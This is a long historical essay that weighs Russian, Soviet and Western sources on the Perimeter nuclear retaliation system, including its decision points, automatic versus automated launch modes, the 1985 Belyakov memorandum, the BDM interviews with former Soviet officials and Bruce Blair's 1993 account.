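# What Russian sources have disclosed about the Perimeter nuclear retaliation system

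## What is Perimeter, and where could a person stop it?

Perimeter is a Russian system for getting a launch order through to nuclear forces after an attack has destroyed the country's leadership or cut its communications. Soviet designers began work on it in the 1970s, it entered service in the mid-1980s, and Russia still operates it. The system includes command missiles, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly, so that missiles on the ground can receive it even if every other line of communication has failed.

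People in the West usually call Perimeter the Dead Hand. They also use that name for a machine that would detect a nuclear attack and order retaliation without any human involvement. Writers often confuse the two, and the main question about Perimeter is how closely it resembles that machine. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Pavel Podvig (2026), who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, considers both uses of the name imprecise. He sees the Dead Hand as the whole Soviet approach to nuclear command, and Perimeter as one of many communication systems within it.

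### A first strike on the leadership

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if someone will still be able to order the retaliation. In the Soviet Union, only the top political and military leaders could authorise a launch, and the General Staff, which directs the armed forces, passed on their orders. An enemy who killed those leaders and destroyed the central command post, in what analysts call a decapitating strike, might have left a large missile force intact but without an order to launch.

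One protection is to launch on warning, which means firing after radars and satellites report incoming missiles but before any of them lands. The leaders are still alive to give the order, but they have minutes to decide and only sensor data to go on, and a false alarm could start a war. The alternative is retaliation after ride-out, in which the state waits until warheads have exploded on its territory and then fires what it has left. This makes false alarms much less dangerous, but the people who should give the order may be dead by then.

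The Soviet Union planned to ride out a nuclear attack before retaliating. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces this choice to a dispute between missile design bureaus in the late 1960s, the so-called small civil war. A government commission settled it in favour of a "deep second strike", which required hardened silos and a command system able to work under nuclear attack. Soviet planners considered launch on warning at the time and rejected it. They did not yet have radars abroad or early-warning satellites, so they could not detect missiles early enough to give the leadership time to respond. They were also confident that many silos would survive, because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy them all. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union started to move towards launch from under attack, in which the response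 could begin while enemy warheads were still arriving, though the order would still be given only after the first explosions.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book that Podvig edited, gives a different account. It describes launch on warning as the main Soviet option, with the early-warning system's "missile attack" signal unlocking the launch order. Podvig later changed his view, partly because of what Gennady Khromov, an official who had taken part in the strategic decisions of the period, told him. The later account deserves more weight for the Soviet years, but present practice is less certain. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its doctrine to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig accepts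 that this wording allows launch on warning but doubts that it is the preferred option, because the geography has not changed. He grants that today's procedure may differ from the Soviet one.

### How an order normally travels

A Russian launch order normally goes through a computer-aided command system called Kazbek, whose portable terminal is Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase". According to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the president, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff each have one. The briefcases send a code to the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles. The code counts as permission only when it arrives from at least two briefcases. Podvig, however, knows of no reliable information on exactly who has to take part. He thinks the Soviet general secretary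 almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

In peacetime the combat systems are physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, so opening a briefcase does not fire anything. The leadership must first issue a preliminary command, which connects the links of the system and makes a later launch order possible, but launches nothing itself. The leaders agree on this command in a conference call over a dedicated secure network named Kavkaz, then transmit it from their Cheget terminals. Any launch order then goes from the General Staff down through the command posts to the crews. Khromov told Podvig in 2002 that the designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

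The Rocket Forces' central command post is in a bunker 30 metres under the town of Vlasikha, near Moscow. Four identical shifts take turns there. According to Ryabikhin, the post communicates with combat posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty. An attacker who wanted to keep the missile force from firing would target this post, the General Staff and the communication lines between them.

### The parts of the system

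Strictly speaking, Perimeter consists of the command missiles and the equipment that launches them. Most descriptions also include the posts and sensors that would determine whether the missiles are launched.

A reserve command post is a protected or airborne post that can issue orders if the main one is gone. Russia has several. One is Object 1335, inside a mountain in the Urals, which was the subject of Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). Others are aircraft, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also lists command posts on trains, which could deploy in a crisis.

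The posts need information on whether nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory. According to the 2001 chapter, this apparently comes from detectors of seismic signals and other effects of a nuclear explosion. The evidence about what happens to the sensor data afterwards is weaker still. Ryabikhin repeats a report that artificial intelligence software forms the core of Perimeter, but he calls it unconfirmed, names no officer or designer as its source, and cites a website about the Russian army.

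Radio links connect the posts to the leadership, to one another and to the command missiles. They carry orders, and if they fail, the loss of contact with the leadership is one of the conditions for acting without it.

The first command missile was a version of the silo-based MR UR-100, which Western governments call the SS-17. Later ones used the mobile Pioneer and Topol missiles. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, calls these mobile versions Gorn and Sirena and adds a successor, Sirena-M, based on the newer Yars missile and due for delivery by 2025. Khodorkovsky is an opposition politician writing in his own newsletter and has no first-hand knowledge of the weapons, but his list of the older types agrees with the 2001 chapter, which cites a published history of a Soviet rocket design centre. In flight, a command missile would continuously transmit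 the launch order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes over the areas where the missile forces are stationed. Silos receive the signal directly, and later versions of the system can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

### From warning to launch

The sequence below is Podvig's reconstruction, made without a Soviet operating manual. In its notes, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001) states that there was almost no information about the Russian command system. It relies mainly on the American analyst Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on nuclear command and control. Podvig's 2025 version still cites Yarynich for the conditions under which a reserve post may act. The outline is consistent across these accounts, but it comes from few independent witnesses.

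The sequence starts when early-warning satellites or radars raise an alarm with a threat level, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Officers at the early-warning and air-defence command centres may have to confirm the alarm before it goes to the General Staff. The most serious alarms may instead go directly to the General Staff, with officers evaluating them afterwards. Once the alarm is validated, a duty officer at the General Staff contacts the leadership over Kavkaz.

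If the leaders agree to act, they send the preliminary command. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high, because it doesn't launch anything. The command makes a launch order physically possible and authorises at least one reserve command post to issue that order later, under certain conditions.

The General Staff then waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. If the leaders are alive and in contact at this stage, they decide how to respond and may choose to do nothing. Khromov believed that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile, perhaps even a single explosion, pass as an accident.

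When the reserve post loses contact, it has to establish that nuclear explosions have taken place and that neither the leadership nor the General Staff's central command post can be reached. If both conditions hold and the post received the preliminary command earlier, it can issue the launch order with its own authorisation codes.

The order goes to the command missiles, which take off and broadcast it. A silo missile that has survived the attack and receives the signal launches automatically, without the crew at its regimental command post going through the launch procedure.

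### Five decision points

A decision point is a step at which a person could allow the sequence to continue or stop it. Podvig's account contains five:

1. Assessing the warning. Is the alarm real?
2. Issuing the preliminary command. Should a later launch order become possible?
3. Judging that the conditions are met. Have nuclear weapons exploded here, and is the leadership out of contact?
4. Issuing the launch order. Given all this, should the missiles fire?
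5. Turning keys at the launchers. Will the crews carry the order out?

Soviet officers have had to judge false warnings of attack. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found no visual confirmation and reported the alarm as false. By then the alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, so his judgement was only advice to his superiors, and he had no switch that could have halted anything. Five years earlier, a radar commander in the Far East had run training data through the combat computer to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The data showed an attack from China. The early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

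There may now be less room for such judgement. According to Ryabikhin, the satellite system's designers later removed a visual channel that operators used to help evaluate the picture. The designers argued that highly qualified people had written the algorithm and kept testing it, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. The threat level now rises automatically, but an operator can still argue over a separate channel that a warning is a mistake and that the system should block it.

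The leaders issue the preliminary command. In January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin claimed to have used his Cheget. Podvig doubts this claim. He adds that even if the terminals had been active, the leaders could have done no more than issue the preliminary command, and no account of the incident suggests that they did. In a crisis, the leaders could issue the command before any alarm. They would then be judging an attack that had not yet happened, and they might not live to revise that judgement.

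Points three and four are separate because a machine can do the first job and leave the second to a human being, though both probably fall to the same few people in the same bunker. Instruments can register a seismic shock and a dead communication line. Whether to destroy another country in response is a different kind of question, and an officer who accepts every reading could still refuse. Podvig writes that it is unknown how much freedom the operators of a reserve post have in this decision.

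The nearest thing to evidence of how officers would respond is an incident from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault automatically sent about thirty Rocket Forces command centres an order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, while everyone else recognised the mistake and ignored the procedure. The order only raised readiness, according to a note in Podvig's 2025 paper. His 2026 post calls it an erroneous preliminary command, which makes it sound like a near-launch, but the note explains that Yarynich, the source of the story, used that term differently. The officers also received the order in peacetime, with no other sign of war, and might behave differently if they had just felt the ground shake.

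When the order arrives by command missile instead of the ordinary route, missiles in silos launch without crews turning keys, so the fifth decision point disappears. Podvig describes launch without crews for silos only; bombers and submarines still need people to operate them. Ryabikhin reports that the newer generation of the regular command system can also send orders directly to launchers, so this feature is not unique to Perimeter. The statement "the missiles launch without human involvement" can therefore be true of Perimeter even though a person may have given the order at point four, a few minutes earlier.

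### Automated and automatic

Russian military writers distinguish between *avtomatizirovannyy* (automated) and *avtomaticheskiy* (automatic). In automated mode, machines gather and present the information and a person takes the final step. In automatic mode, the leadership must still decide to enable the system, but the launch order then follows from the sensor and communication conditions with no further human act. The two modes differ at points three and four.

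According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the original plan for Perimeter included an automatic launch. The supreme commander could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would launch if no stop order arrived within a certain time. The planners rejected this arrangement because the stop order might fail. The chapter concludes that, by all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed Perimeter in that form, and a human order launches the command missiles.

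Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop the system, has since written that it can work in both modes after its modernisation. Podvig replies that this was technically possible in the 1980s too, and that the distinction matters little at a reserve post. If the rule is to issue the order when a red light comes on, he argues, it makes little difference whether an operator turns the key or a wire carries the signal from the light to the lock. That holds for an operator who sees only the light and always obeys it, but the thirty command centres of the 1970s suggest that some would not. Podvig worries more about automation earlier in the sequence, where people assess the warning and issue the preliminary command, and may also end up acting like automatons.

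The terms "automated" and "automatic" are easy to confuse. At one point in the same post, Podvig writes "automated mode" for an arrangement with no further human input, which is automatic mode as defined above. Journalists use both words much more loosely, so a description of what a person does is a safer guide than the term used.

### Official and semi-official disclosure

Russian disclosures about Perimeter also differ in authority. An official disclosure is a statement by a serving officer, a minister or the president, or a declaration the state makes under a treaty. In the best-known case, Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter exists and is on combat duty. Such statements commit the state but tend to contain very little information.

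Semi-official disclosures come from retired officers and designers, state-owned newspapers, veterans' journals and institute histories. They are more detailed, but only some of the speakers had direct knowledge. *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, opens by describing Perimeter as a system of automatic retaliation. The word "automatic" has no evident Russian source, although its use in a state newspaper can look like an admission from close to the government. The article's news came from British and Danish journalists, and its experts teach at Stanford and at a Norwegian military academy.

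A day later, the state broadcaster Vesti carried an interview with the military commentator Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok, which Тюлюбаева (2026) wrote up in *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"*. Khodarenok explained that Perimeter will set the strategic nuclear forces in motion if the enemy has struck Russian territory and there is no contact with the leadership. This explanation is consistent with either a bunker staffed by officers or an empty one.

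## What did the Soviet state say about Perimeter before 1991?

As far as the public record shows, Soviet officials never mentioned Perimeter openly. They kept it secret but do not seem to have denied its existence, as no denial with a speaker, date and wording is known. They may have had no reason to issue one, because no foreign government or newspaper is known to have alleged at the time that the system existed. Есина dates the first press report to 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, when the New York Times published an article by Bruce Blair. A private denial, in arms talks for example, could still turn up in an archive.

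Western leaders confronted Moscow about its illegal biological weapons programme, but no comparable exchange about Perimeter has surfaced. Hoffman (2011), in *The Dead Hand*, a set of slides about his history of the late Cold War, records two exchanges about the biological programme. In June 1990 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Mikhail Gorbachev that she had information about it. He replied that the country apparently had facilities in the field, "but not quite in this direction". In March 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, called the programme colossal, and Gorbachev wondered whether it was all fantasy.

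The Soviet state was also normally silent about its weapons. According to a Western survey of Soviet missiles, reproduced on rvsn.ruzhany.info and apparently dating from 1976, a weapon could go from development to retirement without the Soviet authorities releasing any official information about it. According to Wade (2003), in *Designations of Soviet and Russian Missiles and Spacecraft*, the state published very few missile designations while it existed, so Western writers used American and NATO codes such as SS-17. The silence about Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that the system was special.

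### From decree to combat duty, 1974 to 1985

In the 1960s, Soviet military leaders thought their forces were so vulnerable that retaliating after a surprise attack would be nearly impossible, and they wanted to be able to strike first if they saw an attack coming. Later in the decade, the political leadership insisted on making retaliation a real option, partly through command missiles. This account comes from interviews with former Soviet officials that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, compiled in 1995. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published and summarised them.

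According to missilery.info, a reference site that draws on histories of the design bureaus, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter because planners in the early 1970s feared that an enemy could jam the communications of the Strategic Rocket Forces. On 30 August 1974, in decree 695-227, the government assigned development of a command missile to Yuzhnoye, a design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk. Its engineers finished a preliminary design in December 1975. They had planned to use the MR UR-100 missile but chose an improved version, the MR UR-100 UTTKh. Jets of cold compressed gas kept the command missile's radio unit steady in flight.

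Flight tests began at Baikonur, the test range in Kazakhstan, where the builders had prepared two silos and a special command post for launching the missile remotely. The first command missile flew on 26 December 1979 with a stand-in for the transmitter and reached a peak altitude of about 4,000 kilometres. A state commission under Lieutenant General V. Korobushin, a senior staff officer of the Rocket Forces, had ten missiles but stopped after seven launches, six of them successful and one partly successful. During the tests, combat missiles of three types launched on orders broadcast by a command missile in flight.

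Those combat missiles needed extra antennas and new receivers. The Rocket Forces later made the same changes to all their launchers and command posts, so many people inside the service must have known about a new channel for orders, even if few knew what could activate it. Before the flight tests ended in March 1982, the government also asked for a version that could reach submarines and bombers. The system went on combat duty in January 1985.

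No Soviet spokesman announced any of this. The chronology comes from books published around 2000, two of them histories of design bureaus, so it is semi-official disclosure made long after the event. missilery.info is also careless in places. One line gives 1986 as the end of the tests, and its table of characteristics describes a low-flying missile with a maximum range of 400 kilometres, which is plainly a different weapon. Есина gives the same decree number and month of entry into service, but may depend on the same histories. It identifies the base missile as the UR-100 UTTKh (15A30), while the design-bureau version identifies it as the MR UR-100 UTTKh (15A16). The latter is more likely, because the design-bureau version traces how the engineers changed from one variant to the next.

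These details all concern how an order is transmitted after someone gives it. In the Baikonur tests, the leadership of the Rocket Forces ordered the launch of the command missile. That was appropriate for a test, but it doesn't establish who would give the order in a war.

### The exercise of November 1984

Two months before the system entered service, the armed forces tested a longer chain. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), on 13 November 1984 the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a message that activated a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed the launch order to a command missile, an SS-20, at Kapustin Yar, a test site near the lower Volga. Once the SS-20 had flown within radio range of the SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan, it relayed the order from space. One SS-18 then left its silo and flew to a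 target area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Far East.

*Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper by Beudot that relies heavily on Hoffman's book, dates the first test of Perimeter to 1984. But if the design history is right, command missiles had already triggered launches of other missiles by 1982. The 1984 test probably added the beginning of the chain, which involved the General Staff and a remote radio station.

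The launch site is in dispute. In the version that Есина takes from Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the command missile lifted off from near Polotsk, in Belarus, and sent its order to an SS-18 at Baikonur. Neither version cites a Soviet document, but both put the second missile in Kazakhstan and its target on Kamchatka, so they clearly describe the same event. The type of command missile matters more than the launch site. SS-20 is the Western name for the Pioneer, which travels on a truck and could have been launched from either site. The command missile that entered service in January 1985 was a silo missile, and its two test silos were at Baikonur. If Blair is right that the exercise used an SS-20, it tested the mobile successor rather than the missile that went on duty two months later.

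Blair's figures are not quite consistent. He puts the two launches 40 minutes apart but gives a command missile only 30 minutes of flight in which to send its signal. Rounding or a delay at the SS-18 silo could explain the gap.

American intelligence tracked both missiles and, according to Blair, saw what looked like an unremarkable test. Есина describes this as the moment the Americans learned of the system, in November 1984, but Blair doesn't claim that. In October 1993, a New York Times report carried by the Roanoke Times (1993) said that some American intelligence analysts still considered the system unlikely but possible. The system seems to have stayed secret even though American intelligence observed the test.

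Those sensors could register two launches and the time between them, but what happened inside the radio station could not be observed from outside. Blair, relying on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, writes that a small team there had to carry out mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. Even in his version, people at the General Staff started the sequence, as the leadership would with the preliminary command.

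### The Belyakov memorandum

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Military Industry Department of the Communist Party's ruling Central Committee, wrote an internal paper on ways to make the strategic forces more effective. One of his complaints was that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. He considered the proposal extremely important in both military and political terms. The top command would activate the system in a crisis, and it would then run in automatic mode, although Belyakov called it "automated" rather than "automatic". He added in brackets that the adversary should be notified.

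The memorandum is good evidence about 1985. Belyakov described a fully automatic system as something still to be created, in the same year that Perimeter went on duty. A man in his post could hardly have overlooked a command system that several ministries had spent ten years building, so he very probably did not consider Perimeter fully automatic when it entered service. The memorandum also shows that full automation still had a senior advocate, although the proposal had been neglected.

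The memorandum proves nothing about 1986 or any later year, because a complaint from a powerful official can start a programme as easily as mark the end of one. It is incomplete evidence even for 1985. Belyakov's department dealt with industry, and he had no particular reason to know about an automatic option, which might have been a matter of wiring and standing orders at a reserve command post. Podvig, whose reading of the automatic option has changed over the years, accepts that it was technically possible in the 1980s.

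Former officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had deployed an automatic trigger. In the BDM interviews, Colonel General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped the work. Several others told the interviewers that an automatic trigger, which would react to the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear strike, had been deployed but would be active only in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya's account of this disagreement cites Danilevich and three other men: Korobushin, who had run the flight tests; Vitaly Katayev, who had worked on defence in the Central Committee from 1974 to 1991; and an official named Surikov.

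A trigger that is active only in a crisis is very close to what Belyakov wanted. Someone may have taken up his proposal after 1985, or the officials may have been describing Perimeter loosely, confusing a system that people enable in a crisis with one that then fires without them. The memorandum does not show which is true, but it is evidence against the claim that a fully automatic system was already in place when Perimeter entered service.

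### Why keep a deterrent secret?

Belyakov's remark about notifying the adversary raises a problem that also appears in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when the crisis comes. The title character objects that keeping the machine secret defeats its purpose. A backup system can deter someone planning a decapitating strike only if he knows or suspects that it exists. Otherwise, it is useful only after deterrence has failed.

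The United States, by contrast, kept aircraft in the air around the clock for years and told the Soviets so in order to deter them, the journalist Nicholas Thompson said in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009). Thompson thought the flights had much the same effect as the Soviet system. But the United States had not disclosed everything either. Blair wrote in 1993 that American commanders had long held advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership, but even he, a specialist on nuclear command, could say only that these arrangements "presumably" remained in effect.

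The Soviet state kept quiet about Perimeter partly out of habit. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed showing American visitors the laser site at Sary Shagan, to disprove claims that the Soviet Union was about to break out of the treaty limiting missile defences. According to Hoffman, hardliners objected that the lasers were outdated and that the Americans would not believe what they saw. The Central Committee refused within five days, though the truth would have helped the Soviet case. When Velikhov took Americans there two years later, one of them called the site a relic.

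Beudot quotes Nikita Khrushchev as boasting in 1959 that "our rockets will fire automatically", which was untrue at the time. The quotation is second-hand, and Beudot does not give the occasion. Khrushchev's successors later built a system that resembled what he had described, but they kept quiet about it.

Another explanation is that the system was meant to reassure the Soviet leadership. Beudot argues that Perimeter relieved ageing and frightened leaders of the pressure to fire on a warning that might be false, because retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. According to a general who was at a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button and checked with his defence minister that it was only an exercise. Perimeter could reassure the leaders without the enemy knowing about it, which explains why secrecy did less harm than Strangelove supposed. But it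 would have reassured them equally well if it had been announced, so Beudot's argument doesn't explain why anyone preferred secrecy.

Secrecy may also have protected the equipment. The designers had worried about jamming from the start, and an enemy who knew about the command missiles could look for their launch sites and radio frequencies. But the government could have announced that the system existed without publishing its frequencies. The motive may also have been political, since an official committee of Soviet scientists was campaigning against the nuclear threat in those years and news of a doomsday machine would have embarrassed the committee. No document supports that guess, and Belyakov, who knew the politics of the Central Committee from inside, apparently expected a political gain from telling the adversary.

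Soviet silence about Perimeter is harder to explain if the system was automatic than if it was, as Podvig believes, one communication system among many. Armed forces do not usually publicise their spare radio links, and American planners already had to allow for some Soviet launch order getting through. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes sturdier communications as making retaliation after a surprise attack more feasible. Belyakov linked notifying the adversary to the automatic system he was still asking for.

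## Who first described it publicly in the 1990s, and did they agree?

Bruce Blair published the first known public description of the system in the New York Times on 8 October 1993. An American interviewer working for the Pentagon had already heard about it from several former Soviet insiders, but their testimony remained unpublished for years. All of these accounts include command missiles, but they differ on whether the Soviet Union also built a trigger that could launch those missiles without a person giving the order.

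### The BDM interviews

BDM conducted its interviews for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which wanted to know how well American analysts had understood Soviet intentions. John Hines, who led the study, had been a signals officer in the US Army and learned Russian at an army institute in Germany. The witnesses knew his background. When he told Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, that he knew the Soviet military considered the institute a spy school, Akhromeev smiled and corrected him, saying it was a military intelligence school.

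Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) report in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* that many of their Soviet witnesses disliked tape recorders, especially in 1989 and 1990, when several doubted that the Cold War was over. Some of the records are therefore summaries that the interviewers wrote from notes or memory, rather than transcripts of tapes. To get answers, the interviewers sometimes made provocative statements or mentioned what they had heard elsewhere. They tried to question each man alone, but sometimes had to let the people who arranged the meetings join in.

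These conditions affected the evidence about an automatic trigger because the witnesses had opportunities to hear one another's versions. General Korobushin spoke in the office of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official, who took part in the conversation. Four days later, Hines told General Danilevich that other people had described a last-resort system called the Dead Hand, set off by blast pressure or radiation. Katayev later gave his own interview at the Institute for Defense Studies in Moscow, whose president, Viktor Surikov, was another witness. In three of the interviews, Hines himself introduced the name "Dead Hand".

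BDM completed the study in September 1995. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, compared American interpretations with the Soviet testimony, which gave academics access to some of the material. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the interview volume had no classification markings, but Pentagon reviewers treated it as classified and cut some passages, mainly on nuclear tests and weapons effects. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, did not publish it until 11 September 2009. An earlier version of the interview record, OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, has since become public.

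### What five witnesses told BDM

| Witness and date | Post | How he could know | On an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, December 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | Responsible for the service's control systems | In place, but switched off except in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, December 1992 | General Staff officer, 1964 to 1990 | Adviser on strategy to the chiefs of the General Staff | Command missiles built, automatic launch rejected |
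| A. S. Kalashnikov, April 1993 | Missile and nuclear weapons tester | Compared Soviet and American command systems for the General Staff | Does not mention one |
| Vitaly Katayev, June 1993 | Senior adviser on defence industry, Central Committee | Followed the development of strategic weapons | One of two ways to launch the command missiles |
| Viktor Surikov, September 1993 | Deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, 1976 to 1992 | Says he designed it | Designed, then rejected |

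Korobushin probably had the best access of the five, because he had also chaired the commission that tested the command missiles. He brought up the system himself when Hines asked how the General Staff had reacted to Presidential Directive 59, an American order that, according to press accounts, suggested early strikes on the Soviet leadership. Korobushin replied that such strikes would have been futile. "Right now", he said, the country had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre was gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would launch several command missiles, without anyone pushing a button, from silos more than twice as strong as ordinary ones. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and was to be activated only during a crisis.

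Ellis Mishulovich, Hines's co-author, wrote up Korobushin's answer from notes, and the tense changes partway through. Korobushin says the system is in place "right now", but that it "would have been triggered" by an explosion. The change may be an error in the notes or the translation, or Korobushin may have been describing missiles that existed and a trigger that was once planned.

Under Korobushin's rule that the system was only for a crisis, whether the trigger was active would depend on a judgement that the country was in one. People with access to much of the same information disagreed about that. In the same conversation, Katayev said that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983, but he told Hines that nobody in the General Staff had thought an American attack was really likely.

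Katayev gave a more detailed technical description in June 1993. According to OSD Net Assessment, he said that each command missile served its own cluster of intercontinental missiles and could be launched in two ways. The centre could order the launch directly if the normal procedures would take too long, or the decision-maker there could remove a block, handing control to sensors near each command missile. These sensors would react to light, seismic shock, radiation or air density. Katayev used "Dead Hand" only for the second method, whereas Korobushin had used it for the sensors and missiles together. Once the block is removed, the system Katayev described operates in automatic mode in the strict sense.

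Katayev had explained in an earlier interview that his department dealt with developing weapons, organising their production and handing them over to the forces, but had no control over what the army then did with them. He could therefore have known the design of the trigger well without knowing whether the military had ever connected it.

### The designer and the general

Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Mozzhorin, the director of his institute, and Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, both approved the design. But according to the interview summary by Hines and colleagues, Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and it "was never realized".

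The sharpest contradiction in the interviews is between Korobushin and Surikov. Korobushin said the system was in place, but nine months later Surikov named him as the man who had stopped it. The published volume contains only one interview with Korobushin, so it has no reply from him.

Some of Surikov's story has support. In March 1990, when asked who could explain the analysis behind Soviet strategic decisions, Akhromeev recommended Korobushin. A year later he told Hines that until 1986 or 1987 the General Staff had concentrated on absolute control over nuclear weapons, gesturing as if holding a horse's reins. An officer with that attitude might well have turned down an automatic trigger. But Akhromeev does not mention one in the records of either conversation, and he died in 1991, before Korobushin or Surikov had spoken to Hines about it.

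Surikov also had little reason to invent a rejection, because a designer is more likely to exaggerate the success of his work than its failure. His dates are plausible too. Hines inferred that the decision came after September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. The command missiles had passed their flight tests by then, so Akhromeev could have rejected the trigger and kept the missiles. Surikov's design may be the neglected proposal that Belyakov complained about in 1985, though no document connects them.

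### Danilevich's two answers

Danilevich advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine and directed the writing of their secret manual on strategy. Hines taped only one of the four interviews about the trigger, the one with Danilevich on 14 December 1992, but Danilevich's answers are still hard to interpret.

Danilevich first said that "they" had built a system with missiles. After a strike, once seismic activity had shown it was massive, a missile would take off and signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons. He added that the Americans had built the same type of system earlier. Hines objected that in the American version, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, someone had to push a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich agreed, and said that the missile was launched and the signal then went out automatically. It isn't clear whether he meant the American system, the Soviet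 one or both.

Hines then asked about automatic systems that would guarantee retaliation after the leadership and command centres were destroyed. This time, according to the transcript by Hines and colleagues, Danilevich said that such an idea had existed but was very dangerous, because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. He said it "was rejected and it was not developed in practice". A few words before this quotation are unclear on the tape, and the transcriber offered a guess with a question mark. Soon afterwards, Danilevich listed "the system of automatic missiles" among the working channels for a launch order.

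These statements are compatible if he meant that the missiles transmitted the order automatically but people decided whether to launch them. That is the most natural reading, although the seismic condition in his first answer suggests that instruments had at least some part in the decision. He had also contradicted himself in September 1992, when he counted control systems among the Soviet Union's advantages over the United States and, a few answers later, among the American advantages.

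### Kalashnikov's two missiles in a hundred

Kalashnikov described a command system too weak for anything like the retaliation Korobushin promised. He called communications and control the Soviet "Achilles' Heel". He had reported to the General Staff that the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none. He calculated that after an all-out attack, only 2 per cent of the missiles in surviving silos could be launched. Surikov's institute put the figure at 6 per cent, and the Rocket Forces' own institute put it at 10 per cent.

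Korobushin, by contrast, said that every surviving missile would fire. The two men may have been thinking of different years. Kalashnikov gave no date for his calculation. In a second interview, he placed the communications problem in the late 1960s and early 1970s, although he thought the cable network had never been fixed. If his figures date from before 1985, they explain why the Soviet Union needed command missiles. If they are later, either the command missiles did not work as intended or he left them out of his calculation.

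He didn't mention an automatic trigger, but this is weak evidence against one, because he talked mostly about silos, accuracy and waste in the arms industry, and the records contain no question to him about the Dead Hand in any sense.

### What the interviews leave in dispute

Korobushin and Katayev described the automatic trigger as part of an existing system. Surikov and Danilevich said that it never got beyond a design or an idea. In Korobushin and Katayev's accounts, someone had to activate the trigger first, so none of the four claimed that the Soviet Union had left a machine permanently in charge. They disagreed about whether people or sensors judged, after activation, that an attack had taken place, and whether a person then had to order the launch.

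None of them mentions officers at a reserve post who might refuse to act. Korobushin had run the tests and the control systems, so he should have known about such officers if they existed. In that case, his remark that nobody needed to push a button would be misleading.

### Blair's article

Blair, a former launch-control officer for American Minuteman missiles and later a Pentagon official, was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in 1993. He wrote that Russia still had the system on combat alert and was spending lavishly to modernise it.

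In Blair's version, the General Staff starts the sequence by sending a "fail deadly" message from its war room in Moscow to a radio bunker near Chekhov, 40 miles to the south. The message includes part of the unlock codes that prevent lower commands from launching missiles on their own authority. With this code, the bunker can operate independently. Electronic devices register whether contact with the General Staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby. The equipment then forms a launch order with codes and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Command missiles in silos or on mobile launchers receive the order and take off automatically. The combat missiles, including those on trucks, then launch without any action by their crews. Podvig, by contrast, describes crewless launch only for silos.

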